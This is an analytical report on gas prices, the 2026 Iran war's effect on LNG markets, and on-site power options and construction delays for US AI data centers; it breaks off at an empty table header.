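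In *U.S. natural gas outlook through 2030*, the consultancy ICF argues that the ability to deliver gas, rather than the amount underground, increasingly limits US supply. ICF estimates that the country needs 28 billion cubic feet a day of new pipeline capacity out of its producing regions between 2025 and 2030, equal to a quarter of current production. Revell (2026), in *Strong natural gas production, supplies could ease pressure on winter heating bills*, reports that gas suppliers expect record supply for the coming winter but see extreme cold and nearly full pipelines as the main risks to prices.

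Long pipelines can take as many years to build as transmission lines, for similar reasons. The Mountain Valley Pipeline runs about 300 miles through West Virginia and Virginia and can carry 2 Bcf a day, enough for 12 GW of data centers. Its developers planned to open it in 2018, but lawsuits over permits delayed it for years. Congress then approved it, and gas began to flow in June 2024.

Developers can avoid much of this wait by building closer to the gas. S&P Global has tracked 130 data center projects in North America that would generate power on site, mostly from gas, and found that many are in gas-producing areas. A site beside a large pipeline with spare capacity may need only a few miles of new pipe. This works well for training AI models, which can be done far from users, but it doesn't help a utility in Virginia that has to serve the data centers already there.

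### Prices in 2026 and 2027

The usual benchmark for US gas is the price at Henry Hub, a pipeline junction in Louisiana. It averaged $2.19 per MMBtu in 2024 and $3.53 in 2025, and EIA expects it to average $3.37 in 2026. Demand was high from June through August 2026, but the price averaged only $2.93, 6 percent less than a year earlier, according to Enerdata's *US Henry Hub gas prices declined by 6% despite record summer heat* (2026).

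EIA forecasts an average of $2.88 for 2027. In January 2026, it expected a much higher price.

| Date of EIA's forecast | Expected Henry Hub average for 2027, per MMBtu |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | Just under $4.60 |
| June 2026 | About $3.45 |
| October 2026 | $3.16 |
| November 2026 | $2.88 |

In January, EIA expected new LNG terminals to increase demand faster than producers could increase supply (*We expect Henry Hub natural gas spot prices to fall slightly*, 2026). Exports grew, but production grew more. By June, according to Rigzone's *USA EIA Raises 2026, 2027 Henry Hub Price Forecasts* (2026), EIA had raised its production forecast and cut its price forecast by $1.13. One reason was that oil prices jumped during the war with Iran, which encouraged companies to drill for oil in fields that also produce gas.

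The price forecast fell by more than a third in ten months and could rise again as quickly. In its November forecast, EIA assumed a mild start to the winter and an average price of $2.87 from November through March. On December 1, gas futures rose 6 percent to about $3.59, a quarter above that average, according to the Chinese news bulletin *美国天然气期货日内大涨6%* (每日经济新闻, 2026).

The campaign group Oil Change International expects gas prices to rise in the longer run. It argues in *Pay Baby Pay* that the two cheapest producing regions, the Permian and Appalachian basins, can't by themselves meet the growth in demand from LNG and data centers. Producers would then have to drill more in the Haynesville field of Louisiana and Texas, where gas costs more to produce. ICF also expects a tighter market, but with prices only $0.35 above the 2019–2024 average. Low prices in 2026 are evidence against an immediate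 shortage, but weak evidence about 2030, because the LNG terminals under construction aren't buying gas yet.

### Fuel and the cost of computing

An increase of $4 per MMBtu would more than double the 2026 price of gas. A plant that burns 7 MMBtu per megawatt-hour would then pay $28 more per megawatt-hour for fuel, or 2.8 cents more per kilowatt-hour.

With overhead, an Nvidia H100 chip can draw 1.75 kilowatts, or 1.05 kilowatts on average at 60 percent of capacity. The increase therefore adds about 3 cents to the hourly cost of running the chip, which is 1.2 percent of an hourly rental price of $2.40. At full power, it would add about 2 percent.

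Epoch AI's figures lead to a similar result. *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) cites an estimate of about $1,000 a year for the electricity an H100 uses in the United States, and reports that the chip can earn more than $15,000 a year in rent. An extra 3 cents an hour adds about $260 a year, which is a quarter of the electricity bill but less than 2 percent of the rent.

A data center that buys power from the market could face the same increase even if much of the local electricity comes from solar or nuclear plants. In wholesale markets, the most expensive plant needed at a given hour usually sets the price that every plant receives, and that plant often burns gas. A long-term contract at a fixed price would delay or avoid the increase.

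Fuel costs matter more to companies with thin profit margins. For a 1 GW site running constantly, a $4 increase in the gas price adds about $245 million a year. A site that earns $10 billion in revenue and keeps 30 percent as profit would lose about 8 percent of that profit, but one that keeps 5 percent would lose about half. Smaller AI cloud companies with large debts are the most exposed, unless their contracts let them pass the cost on to customers.

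Expensive gas would hurt other electricity customers more. An average American home uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, so paying an extra 2.8 cents for each would add nearly $300 to its annual electricity bill, not counting any increase in the cost of gas heat. Households vote for the officials who appoint or serve as utility regulators. If voters blame data centers for their bills, states may restrict building more of them, so expensive gas could slow AI even though AI companies could afford it.

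Electricity prices can still rise when gas is cheap. EIA's October 2026 *Short-Term Energy Outlook* forecast that wholesale electricity prices in 2026 would be 11 percent higher than in 2025 nationally and 41 percent higher in the PJM region. Gas prices at Henry Hub were slightly lower than in 2025, so they can't explain either increase. EIA attributes the national rise mainly to extreme weather, including a severe winter storm.

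### What the Iran war did to gas prices

The war that began on February 28, 2026, caused a much larger price shock than $4. It was also a natural experiment, because it cut off a large share of the LNG that Europe and Asia depend on, while the United States kept its own supply.

Attacks on ships largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. More than 10 Bcf of LNG a day, about 20 percent of the world's supply, had passed through it, mostly from Qatar. On March 18, an attack on Qatar's main export plant, Ras Laffan, damaged 17 percent of the country's LNG capacity. Repairs could take up to five years, according to EUCI's *U.S. natural gas exports set to rise 30% by 2027*.

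Epoch AI reported that gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70 percent by early April. Prices eased later that month, then climbed much higher. The April prices below come from EIA's *International LNG prices rise amid Strait of Hormuz closure* (2026), the February and October prices from EIA's November outlook, and the November prices from Maritime Logistics Professional's *US LNG Exports Hit 12 Million Ton Record in November* (2026).

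| 2026 | Europe, per MMBtu | East Asia, per MMBtu |
|---|---|---|
| February average | $11.27 | $10.82 |
| Week ending April 24 | $14.80 | $16.02 |
| October average | $28.51 | $28.59 |
| November average | $28.30 | $29.50 |

Over the first eight weeks, the Henry Hub price fell by 9 percent. Foreign buyers would have paid more than Americans did, but they can buy US gas only if a terminal can liquefy it. In March, US terminals were already exporting 94 percent of the amount the government allowed. They could export little more, so producers had to sell the rest of their gas at home, where winter was ending and storage was ample.

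The entrepreneur Tony Pan predicted in April, in *What war in the Middle East means for AI*, that the shortage abroad would also tighten the US gas market and raise the cost of AI in the US. US companies did export more as new terminals opened. In November they shipped a record 12.06 million metric tons, or about 19 Bcf a day, roughly 2 Bcf a day more than in February. But US production grew enough to cover the increase, and gas cost less that summer than a year earlier.

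The war is an imperfect test of how an LNG shortage affects American buyers, because high oil prices also increased US gas production. Buyers may have benefited from that in a way they wouldn't in another LNG shortage. Full terminals will also protect them less over time, because at a price difference of about $25, exporters will fill each new terminal as soon as it opens, leaving less gas for American buyers.

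If US data centers had to pay the European price from November, their gas would cost about $25 more per MMBtu. By the same method as before, that would add 18 cents per GPU-hour, or about 8 percent of a $2.40 rental price. The increase would make some projects unprofitable, but a company that expected high revenue from its chips would keep them running.

The shortage had not ended by late 2026. In early October, *Gas Outlook Monthly* (Gas Outlook, 2026) reported that only a few LNG tankers were getting out through the strait and that energy executives did not expect a quick return to normal. Japan's JERA, the world's largest LNG buyer, expected the disruption to last into the winter, according to *World's top LNG buyer sees Qatar supply disruption persisting into winter* (The National, 2026).

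### Chip factories, data centers and Gulf money

Most AI chips come from Taiwan and much of their memory from South Korea, and both places import LNG to generate electricity. But in April, Epoch AI judged that the war was unlikely to interrupt chip production. The chipmaker TSMC used 25 TWh of electricity in 2024, around 8 percent of Taiwan's consumption, but spent only about $3 billion on it, roughly 3 percent of its revenue. More than half of TSMC's revenue is operating profit, and Epoch AI estimated that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten its factories.

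That argument applies to high prices but not to a physical shortage. Pan noted that Taiwan keeps less than two weeks of LNG in reserve, so a blocked shipping route could force it to ration electricity no matter how much TSMC was willing to pay. But Epoch AI expected chip factories to be the last industrial customers to lose power, and Taiwan's government said a major LNG producer had promised to supply the island.

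Chip factories also need helium to cool silicon wafers. Qatar extracts helium from its natural gas, and Ras Laffan supplied about 30 percent of the world total. Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* reported that helium prices rose sharply after the attacks and that the credit rating agency Moody's had warned about the shortage. Epoch AI thought chipmakers could outbid most other helium users, though it was less confident about this than about electricity. The world's stock of AI chips was still growing quickly in July, which is reassuring, but many of those chips entered production before the war.

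Epoch AI expected data center owners who had already bought chips to keep running them unless energy became extraordinarily expensive, but thought developers who had not started building might give up if total costs rose by 10 to 20 percent. It made this judgment when gas prices were up by about 70 percent. By October, they were about 150 percent above their February level. In Europe, that was an increase of about $17 per MMBtu, which would add 13 cents per GPU-hour at a data center that paid the full cost, or about 5 percent of a $2.40 rental price. That is below Epoch AI's range, but some projects with weak finances may still be abandoned.

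Canceling projects in Europe or Asia wouldn't necessarily reduce the world's total AI computing, because companies could build in the United States instead. That would add to demand for US grid connections and turbines.

The war also damaged data centers directly when drone strikes hit three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in early March. Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a site under construction for OpenAI that may eventually grow to 5 GW. But Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10 percent of the world's AI data centers, so losing every planned site there would not greatly reduce the total.

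Epoch AI thought the loss of Gulf investment might do more damage. Gulf states have reportedly committed about $300 billion to AI in total, and a long closure would cut the oil revenue that pays for it. But Epoch AI estimated that they actually invest tens of billions of dollars a year, while it expected worldwide AI spending to pass $1 trillion a year soon. Most of the money for that worldwide spending comes from large technology companies and the bond market.

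Oil revenue has probably held up better than Epoch AI feared. EIA estimated in October that the United Arab Emirates had restored all its lost oil production by August, and that Saudi Arabia was producing about 16 percent less in September than before the war. Oil averaged $114 a barrel that month, compared with $69 in 2025. At that price, both countries could earn more than before the war if they could get most of their oil to market. However, attacks briefly shut Saudi Arabia's main bypass pipeline in September. Qatar is in a weaker position because it depends more on LNG, and its damaged plants may take years to repair.

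## Can AI companies make their own power instead?

A company that can't get grid power in time can build a power plant next to its data center, though the electricity usually costs more. Epoch AI argues in *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) that AI companies will pay the higher price, so a slow grid will delay them only briefly.

### Why AI companies would pay more

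Epoch AI estimates that the chips in the most advanced data centers cost about ten times as much as the power. Even if the price of power tripled, power would still cost much less than the chips. A company that has decided to buy the chips therefore has little reason to wait for cheap electricity, and can use sources that a utility would reject as too expensive. For example, a plant with small aeroderivative turbines can cost over 50 percent more than a combined-cycle plant, but it can start running 18 to 24 months after the order instead of 36 to 48.

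Epoch AI assumed that AI in the United States would need about 100 GW by 2030 and looked for sources that could supply it:

- **Gas.** GE Vernova and Siemens Energy plan to make more than 200 GW of turbines by 2030 for customers worldwide.
- **Solar.** If the country keeps adding 40 GW a year, it will add 200 GW in five years. Epoch AI counts a fifth of that, or 40 GW, as usable by data centers.
- **Flexible demand.** The Duke University study found room for 76 to 126 GW of data centers that cut their power use at peak hours.

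US customers provided 20 to 40 percent of the turbine makers' revenue, so they might get 40 to 80 GW of the 200 GW of gas capacity. Grid planners would count about 80 percent of that as dependable, or 32 to 64 GW. Adding solar brings the total to between 72 and 104 GW, which AI companies would have to share with every other buyer of electricity. To reach 100 GW, they would also need flexible demand, or they would have to outbid other customers for turbines. SemiAnalysis forecasts about 260 GW of new US data centers by 2030, far more than this supply could power. Epoch AI thought growth on that scale was possible but doubted it would happen.

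Epoch AI concluded that power shortages would probably add "months — but not years" to construction. This is more plausible than it may seem given the long waits for equipment, because a data center itself takes 18 to 36 months to build. A power source that takes 24 months causes little delay if the company orders it when construction starts.

### Comparing the sources

*How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, December 2025) describes the gas-fired equipment that data centers can buy. Most of the figures below for turbines, engines and fuel cells come from it. The solar figures come mainly from *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026).

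| Source | Time to power | Unit size | Cost per kWh | Reliability | Yearly production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines | 12 to 36 months for delivery, then a few weeks | 5 to 60 MW | About 6 cents | Good with one or two spare units | No industry total; Caterpillar averaged 0.6 GW in 2020–24 |
| Piston engines | 15 to 24 months | 3 to 20 MW | About 6 cents | Good, since one failure removes little power | No industry total |
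| Fuel cells | A few weeks to install, after delivery | 0.3 MW | 7 to 9 cents | Good, but cells wear out in 5 to 6 years | Bloom Energy aimed for 2 GW by the end of 2026 |
| Boilers with steam turbines | About 3 years | 50 to 300 MW | About 7 cents | Large units need large backups | No industry total |
| Solar with batteries | 2 years | Any size | 27 cents in West Texas | 99 percent of hours, by design | 55 GW of panels from US factories in 2025, plus imports |
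| Nuclear | About 3 years for a restart, a decade for a new reactor | 600 to 1,100 MW | Restart contracts are private | High, apart from stops to refuel | Only a few idle reactors can restart |

The gas-fired costs are rough calculations that cover only equipment and fuel. They spread the purchase price over 15 years at 7 percent interest, assume the equipment produces 80 percent of its rated output, and use the 2026 average gas price of $3.37 per MMBtu. They also assume that turbines use 10 MMBtu of gas per megawatt-hour, engines 8.5, fuel cells 6 to 7 and boilers 10.5.

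Maintenance, spare units and gas delivery can raise these costs substantially. Newkirk and colleagues estimated the full cost of power from an aeroderivative plant at 25 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour for a small data center (10 to 20 MW) in eastern Colorado, with gas at $7.70 per MMBtu. Larger gas plants were much cheaper per kilowatt-hour.

Piston engines work like car engines, though a large one can be more than 45 feet long. They run at 600 to 700°C, so makers can build most parts from ordinary iron and steel and don't need the foundries that cast turbine blades. Some manufacturers, such as Finland's Wärtsilä, sell nearly the same engines for ships. But engines need frequent maintenance. A 2 GW plant would need at least 400 engines of 5 MW each. If each needs a minor service every 2,000 hours, the staff would do almost five a day.

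Fuel cells produce electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning fuel. In Bloom Energy's fuel cells, charged oxygen particles pass through a ceramic layer and combine with hydrogen from natural gas, which produces an electric current. The process emits carbon dioxide but few of the pollutants that make air permits hard to get. Fuel cells use gas about as efficiently as a combined-cycle plant, but they cost $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, roughly twice as much as turbines or engines.

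Developers are reconsidering boilers, an older technology. A boiler burns gas to make steam, which drives a turbine. This uses more fuel than a combined-cycle plant, but the turbine blades are easier to make because steam is much cooler than the gas inside a gas turbine. *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power* (Robb, 2026) reports that new orders for gas turbines will be delivered in 2032.

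The Ohio boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox has a $2.4 billion contract for a boiler plant that will serve the data center developer Applied Digital. The plant will have four units of 300 MW each, according to POWER Magazine's *Babcock & Wilcox Will Deliver 1.2 GW of Gas-Fired Capacity*, so the contract price is $2,000 per kilowatt. In January 2026, the company expected to deliver the power by the end of 2028, according to its *Babcock and Wilcox Selects Siemens Energy to Supply Steam Turbine Generator Sets* (2026).

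Nuclear power can add little this decade. Latitude Media's *The Great Electron Race* reports that Constellation Energy plans to restart an idle reactor for Microsoft, and NextEra plans to restart one for Google. Together, the reactors could supply about 1.4 GW, and in late 2025 their owners planned to reopen them in 2027 and 2029. The newest large US reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took about 11 years to build.

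A data center can also connect to a reactor that is already running, but this doesn't increase the electricity supply. Amazon plans to draw up to 1.2 GW by 2032 from the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas, which already supplies the state's grid. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues explain that a 2025 Texas law lets regulators reject such deals or require the data center to cut its demand in emergencies.

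### How much is running

Companies have announced far more on-site power than they have built. The table shows the status of some of the largest projects.

| Site | On-site generation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, around Memphis, Tennessee | More than 500 MW of turbines | Deployed by December 2025 |
| OpenAI and Oracle, Abilene, Texas | 360 MW from ten turbines | Deployed by December 2025 |
| Meta, New Albany, Ohio | Two plants, each supplying 200 MW | Under construction in late 2025 |
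| Vantage, Shackelford County, Texas | 2.3 GW of piston engines | Planned in December 2025 |
| Applied Digital | 1.2 GW of boilers and steam turbines | Due by the end of 2028 |

The Memphis and Abilene sites together had about 0.9 GW at the end of 2025. Pandey and colleagues wrote that every major AI cluster except xAI's ran on grid power at that time, although some used generators as a supplement or temporary source. The world's largest fuel cell plants produced only tens of megawatts.

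By September 2026, SemiAnalysis had counted 75 GW of firm orders for on-site generation. Even if the capacity at Memphis and Abilene had tripled by then, it would have equaled less than 4 percent of those orders. The two projects are good evidence that a determined company can power a site of several hundred megawatts this way, but weaker evidence that the whole industry can do it at once.

xAI's site shows how fast the approach can be. It built its first 100,000-GPU cluster, Colossus, in about four months in 2024. xAI rented 16 MW turbines that fit on ordinary trucks, which let it skip the factory queue, and added 34 truck-mounted engines. A rented turbine is the fastest source of all, but rental companies own only so many.

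### Spare generators and sudden swings

The US grid delivers power about 99.93 percent of the time because thousands of plants back one another up. A data center that makes all its own power needs its own backup. Pandey and colleagues give three examples of plants that supply 200 MW:

| Equipment | Total capacity | Extra capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 26 engines of 11 MW | 286 MW | 43% |
| 9 aeroderivative turbines of 30 MW | 270 MW | 35% |
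| One of Meta's Ohio plants, with 15 turbines and 15 engines | 306 MW | 53% |

In the engine plant, 23 engines run at about 80 percent of full power, and three more stand by or undergo maintenance. If a running engine fails, the other 22 increase their output to replace it. In the turbine plant, seven turbines run at about 95 percent, an eighth starts if one fails, and a ninth provides cover during maintenance. Meta's plant uses several models, probably because its builder, the pipeline company Williams, bought whatever it could get in time.

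The extra 86 MW of engines in the first plant would cost about $150 million to $170 million. A 200 MW site that earns $2 billion a year makes that much in a month. Spares are harder to justify with large turbines, because a site that depends on one 400 MW turbine needs another 400 MW as backup.

AI companies can also save money by accepting more downtime, as Meta does with its 99 percent uptime target. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think this removes one of the main cost barriers to on-site power. Many companies also plan to rely on their own plants only until the grid connection is ready. The plants then become backup and can replace diesel generators, which cost about $1 million per megawatt.

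Training is also hard to power because thousands of chips start and pause their calculations together, so a site's demand can jump or fall by megawatts in less than a second. The turbines and generators on a large grid have enough momentum to absorb some of these swings, but a small plant may need extra equipment to smooth them. xAI uses Tesla batteries for this, and some engine makers supply heavy flywheels that store energy for a few seconds.

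### What a faster start is worth

Newkirk and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, put a price on waiting for power. They simulated AI data centers at 4,317 evenly spaced locations across the continental United States and compared four options at each:

- solar panels and batteries with alternating current (AC)
- solar panels and batteries with direct current (DC)
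- a gas plant with diesel backup and no grid connection
- a grid connection

Solar panels and batteries produce DC, and chips use DC, but US power lines and most data centers carry AC. A site that uses DC throughout needs no inverters, which convert DC to AC, and loses less energy. In the simulations, DC made solar power 18 percent cheaper on average, saving about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a site with 100,000 GPUs in the Permian Basin of West Texas, DC reduced the cost from 33 cents to 27.

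Unless otherwise stated, every on-site system had to meet the data center's full demand in at least 99 percent of hours. For solar, the longest cloudy spell therefore matters more than the year's total sunshine. A site in Colorado and one in northern California received about the same sunlight, but solar power cost 21 cents in Colorado and 61 cents in northern California, where fog can last for days.

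The assumed waits differ by option:

| Option | Wait | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Solar with batteries | 24 months | Earlier research and industry experts |
| Gas plant | About 48 months | 36 months for the turbine, then the last 30 percent of a 40-month construction job |
| Grid | 2.5 to 5 years | How long power plants in each region waited to connect |

If energy cost is all that matters, the grid usually wins. Newkirk and colleagues therefore added the value of the computing a company loses while it waits:

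Lost computing = number of idle GPUs × hours idle × rental price per GPU-hour

They used a rental price of $2.40, from a May 2025 index for Nvidia's H100. The full formula is:

Adjusted cost = Σ [(*C*ₜ + *O*ₜ + *V*ₜ) ÷ (1 + *r*)^(*t* + 0.5)] ÷ Σ [*E*ₜ ÷ (1 + *r*)^(*t* + 0.5)]

In each year *t*, *C* is spending on construction, *O* is the cost of running the system, *V* is the value of lost computing, and *E* is the electricity delivered. The discount rate *r* is 7 percent, which gives less weight to later years. The sums cover the same period of about 27 years for every option, so a system that starts late also has fewer years to deliver electricity.

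### The 100,000-chip case

The 100,000 GPUs sit in 12,500 servers that draw 7.3 kilowatts each on average, for a total of 91 MW. If cooling adds 13 percent, the site uses 103 MW, or about 900 million kilowatt-hours a year. Solar power at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour would then cost about $190 million more a year than grid power at 6 cents.

A month has about 730 hours, so a one-month delay costs about $175 million in lost computing (100,000 × 730 × $2.40). A year of expensive electricity costs only slightly more than a one-month delay.

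Putting these figures into the formula gives the following costs per kilowatt-hour.

| Option | Wait | Electricity | Lost computing | Adjusted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC solar with batteries | 2 years | 27 cents | 41 cents | 68 cents |
| Fast grid connection | 3 years | 6 cents | 65 cents | 71 cents |
| Slow grid connection | 5 years | 6 cents | 121 cents | 127 cents |

Solar costs slightly less than a grid connection that takes three years, and about half as much as one that takes five. Waiting four years for a gas plant would lose 92 cents' worth of computing per kilowatt-hour, so gas would cost more than solar in this comparison even if the electricity itself were free.

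DC solar had the lowest adjusted cost in 85 percent of locations nationwide, and the grid did in the other 15 percent, including parts of East Texas and Georgia where power costs less than 6 cents and a connection takes about three years. If gas plants could start in three years instead of four, solar would have the lowest adjusted cost in about 55 percent of locations, gas in 35 percent and the grid in 9 percent. Gas would do best in less sunny areas such as the upper Midwest and the Appalachians.

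These percentages are of little use in deciding where companies should build next. The study gives an empty stretch of desert the same weight as Northern Virginia, and it assumes that a company can easily obtain thousands of acres. It also leaves out piston engines, fuel cells, rented turbines, and the common plan of using generators for a few years before switching to the grid. In many places, one of these options might be cheaper than solar.

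The DC design is also unproven at this scale. Few electricians have experience with it, and some of the safety equipment is not yet on the market. With ordinary AC equipment, the West Texas site would pay 33 cents, and its adjusted cost would rise to about 74 cents. That is slightly more than a fast grid connection but far less than a slow one.

### Would the chips sit idle?

The value of getting power sooner depends heavily on the assumption that every chip would sit unused until the site had power. That can be true for a company whose chips have already arrived. In 2025, Microsoft's chief executive said the company had chips it couldn't plug in.

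If chips are scarce, however, a site that gets power a year early may still have to wait for them. A company with spare room at another data center can send its chips there, so a delay at the new site costs it much less. Newkirk and colleagues justify the rental price by noting that an owner could rent its chips to others. But chips can earn rent only in a building with power, and an owner who finds one loses less than the full $2.40.

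In the study's results, a GPU-hour at the median location has to be worth at least $1.61 for DC solar to beat the grid. That is 67 percent of $2.40, so the grid would be cheaper there if fewer than about two thirds of the chips would have sat idle. In the West Texas example, halving the number of idle chips lowers the adjusted cost to about 48 cents for solar and 39 cents for a three-year grid connection. Solar would still beat a five-year connection, which would cost about 67 cents.

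A company that has not yet bought its chips loses less by waiting than one that has, because part of the $2.40 would go toward paying for the chips. If the company would keep 30 percent as profit, postponing the purchase costs it 72 cents per GPU-hour, less than half of the $1.61 threshold.

However, a leading AI company may earn much more from a chip than the rental price. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate from Anthropic's sales that it earns tens of billions of dollars in revenue per gigawatt each year. Newkirk and colleagues size the power supply for 100,000 GPUs at 131 MW, so a gigawatt would support about 760,000 GPUs, and renting them out at $2.40 an hour each would bring in about $16 billion a year. If an AI company earned twice that, on-site solar could make sense even if only about a third of its chips would otherwise have sat idle. Such companies have the strongest reason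 to generate their own power, while a cloud company with thin profits and no chips on order may do better to wait.

### Air permits

Gas-burning generators emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Large plants usually need an air permit before construction begins. Pandey and colleagues say this can take a year or more even in Texas, where permits are relatively quick. A company can apply while it waits for the equipment, but if it rents turbines, they may arrive months before it has permission to run them.

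xAI's turbines in Memphis ran without permits at first. The county health department approved 15 of them in July 2025, about a year after the cluster opened. For its next site, Colossus 2, xAI put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Pandey and colleagues describe this as a new way to choose a site, because a company near a border can use whichever state issues a permit first.

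The strategy led to a lawsuit in which the NAACP, a civil rights organization, accuses xAI of illegally installing and running dozens of gas turbines, according to Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit*. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports the allegation that each year the site emits more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer.

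On October 30, 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, ruling that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion as reported by CNBC. The judge did not decide whether xAI broke the law. If other courts reach the same conclusion about mobile sources, companies may no longer be able to put turbines on trailers and start them before getting a permit.

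State officials have been more favorable to the project. Mississippi's permit board upheld its approval of 41 permanent turbines at Southaven after a hearing on November 9 and 10 (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). SpaceX, which acquired xAI, now owns the plant. So far, the company has moved faster by taking on legal risk. A smaller company might not find a lender willing to accept that risk.

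### Land and gas supply

Solar power avoids air pollution and fuel costs but takes up a lot of land. If panels produce a quarter of their rated output on average, a data center that uses 1 GW around the clock needs 4 GW of panels, plus more for cloudy weather. Newkirk and colleagues assume about 4.2 acres per megawatt, so 4 GW of panels would cover roughly 17,000 acres, a little more than the area of Manhattan. Epoch AI's higher land-use figure would give about twice the area of Manhattan.

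The country has enough sunny land for thousands of such sites, but it is hard to find a single large piece that a company can buy and get permission to use within two years. As of December 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data center that would run mainly on solar power. If solar were the best choice in most of the country, companies in such a hurry should have been planning some. Land, unfamiliar equipment and the risk of long cloudy spells probably discourage them more than the simulations suggest.

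Gas generators need little land, but they have to be near a pipeline with spare capacity. The ones that are quickest to install burn more fuel, so they need more pipeline capacity. A site without a grid connection also needs firm (guaranteed) pipeline service. If that requires a long new pipeline, the company may wait as long as it would have for a grid connection.

### Can factories make enough equipment?

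Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site generation to power well over half of new US data centers from 2028. They give two main reasons. Most companies that plan on-site plants want them to start in 2027 or 2028, while promised grid connections often slip toward 2030. A company also has more control over the schedule of its own plant than over a utility's schedule.

This forecast requires far more generators than companies have ordered. If annual additions of data center capacity grow evenly from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030, companies will add about 205 GW from 2028 through 2030. To power half of that themselves, just over 100 GW, with 40 percent extra capacity for spares, they would need roughly 145 GW of generators. That is about twice the 75 GW on firm order in September 2026. Some data centers will keep a grid connection as backup and need fewer spares, which would narrow the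 gap.

Buyers placed those orders with many suppliers. By the end of 2025, 12 companies had each sold more than 400 MW of on-site gas generation to US data centers. In June 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that getting around the shortage of large turbines had proved much easier than many people feared. They also reported a surge in turbines for resale.

But buyers now have to wait for the alternatives too. Lead times for aeroderivative turbines had reached 18 to 36 months by the end of 2025 and were still rising. Boom Supersonic expects its 2027 production to include only 200 MW of the turbines that Crusoe ordered. In August 2026, Babcock & Wilcox reserved 20 steam turbine sets totaling 1 GW, although it had not announced customers for all of them, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Akron's B&W Buys 1 GW of Turbines for Gas-Fired Data Centers* (2026). Buyers of large gas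 turbines did the same before the wait for those turbines stretched into the 2030s.

Most makers are expanding cautiously. In late 2025, Caterpillar planned to increase turbine production to 2.5 times its 2024 level by 2030, and Boom aimed to make 2 GW a year by 2029. If Caterpillar's 2024 output matched its recent average of 0.6 GW a year, the two companies and Bloom Energy would make about 5.5 GW a year by 2030. SemiAnalysis expects demand to pass 50 GW a year in 2029. Engines and larger turbines would have to provide most of the rest.

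If lead times stay the same, a data center opening in mid-2030 would need to order its small turbines or engines between mid-2027 and the end of 2028. Manufacturers therefore have a year or two to add capacity. Engine makers are best placed to do so because they need few of the rare castings that limit turbine production. But one of them, Wärtsilä, has promised only gradual growth while it waits to see whether data center demand lasts.

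## Are data centers late, and is power the reason?

Many AI data centers open later than their developers announced, but the firms that track construction disagree about how many. In the first half of 2026, one firm expected up to half of the year's new capacity to be late, while another had barely changed its forecast. Power is only one cause, since builders also run short of electricians and cooling equipment, and some projects never had a realistic opening date.

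### The competing counts

The best-known estimate of data center delays comes from Sightline Climate, a research company that follows energy projects. In February, Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent of the capacity due to open in 2026 not to open by the end of the year. Its *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) counted 777 data centers larger than 50 MW that developers had announced since 2024. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW of capacity, were due to open in 2026, but only about 5 GW of that was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no visible progress, and a large data center usually takes 12 to 18 months to build.

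Those figures cover the whole world. On April 1, Bloomberg used Sightline's data in a story about the United States, where about 12 GW was due. Knuhtsen and colleagues say about 5 GW of that was under construction, but KSST Radio's *Half of Planned U.S. Data Centers for 2026 Delayed or Canceled* (2026) puts the amount at a third, or 4 GW. Sightline's worldwide figure for construction is also 5 GW, so some accounts probably confused the two.

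The claim became stronger as other outlets repeated it. TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* describes the delays as likely, but the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* presents the forecast as something that has already happened. Sightline knew of only nine canceled projects, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Its forecast also implied a record year, because even if half of the 16 GW came late, 8 GW would still open in 2026, compared with nearly 6 GW in 2025.

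In spring 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that about 40 percent of US data center projects due that year would be more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026). The widely quoted figure was based on data from SynMax, which tracks construction by satellite.

According to SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did*, the company records when builders clear the land and put up the first structure, then estimates an opening date from how long earlier projects took after those steps. At one site due to open on June 30, 2026, builders cleared the land in September 2025 and put up the first structure in March 2026. The shell was still unfinished in late April, so SynMax's middle estimate for the opening was April 2027. It expected another building, due at the end of 2027, to open more than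 seven months early.

The largest projects in the *Financial Times* story were two Texas campuses for OpenAI. The one in Shackelford County is planned to have 10 buildings and 1.4 GW of capacity, with delivery in the second half of 2026. In early April, satellite images showed six cleared plots, with signs of construction on only one. SynMax said one building might be ready by the end of the year, but thought 2027 was more realistic. OpenAI and Oracle both said that their projects were on schedule.

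In response to the headlines, Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reported in June that their forecast for the end of 2026 had changed little over six months. It had changed by about 1 percent for North American sites that large cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5 percent for sites that developers build to lease.

The table adds two earlier SynMax estimates, one from 2025 and one from *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress*, and an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that The Register reported.

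| Source and date | Starting total | Finding |
|---|---|---|
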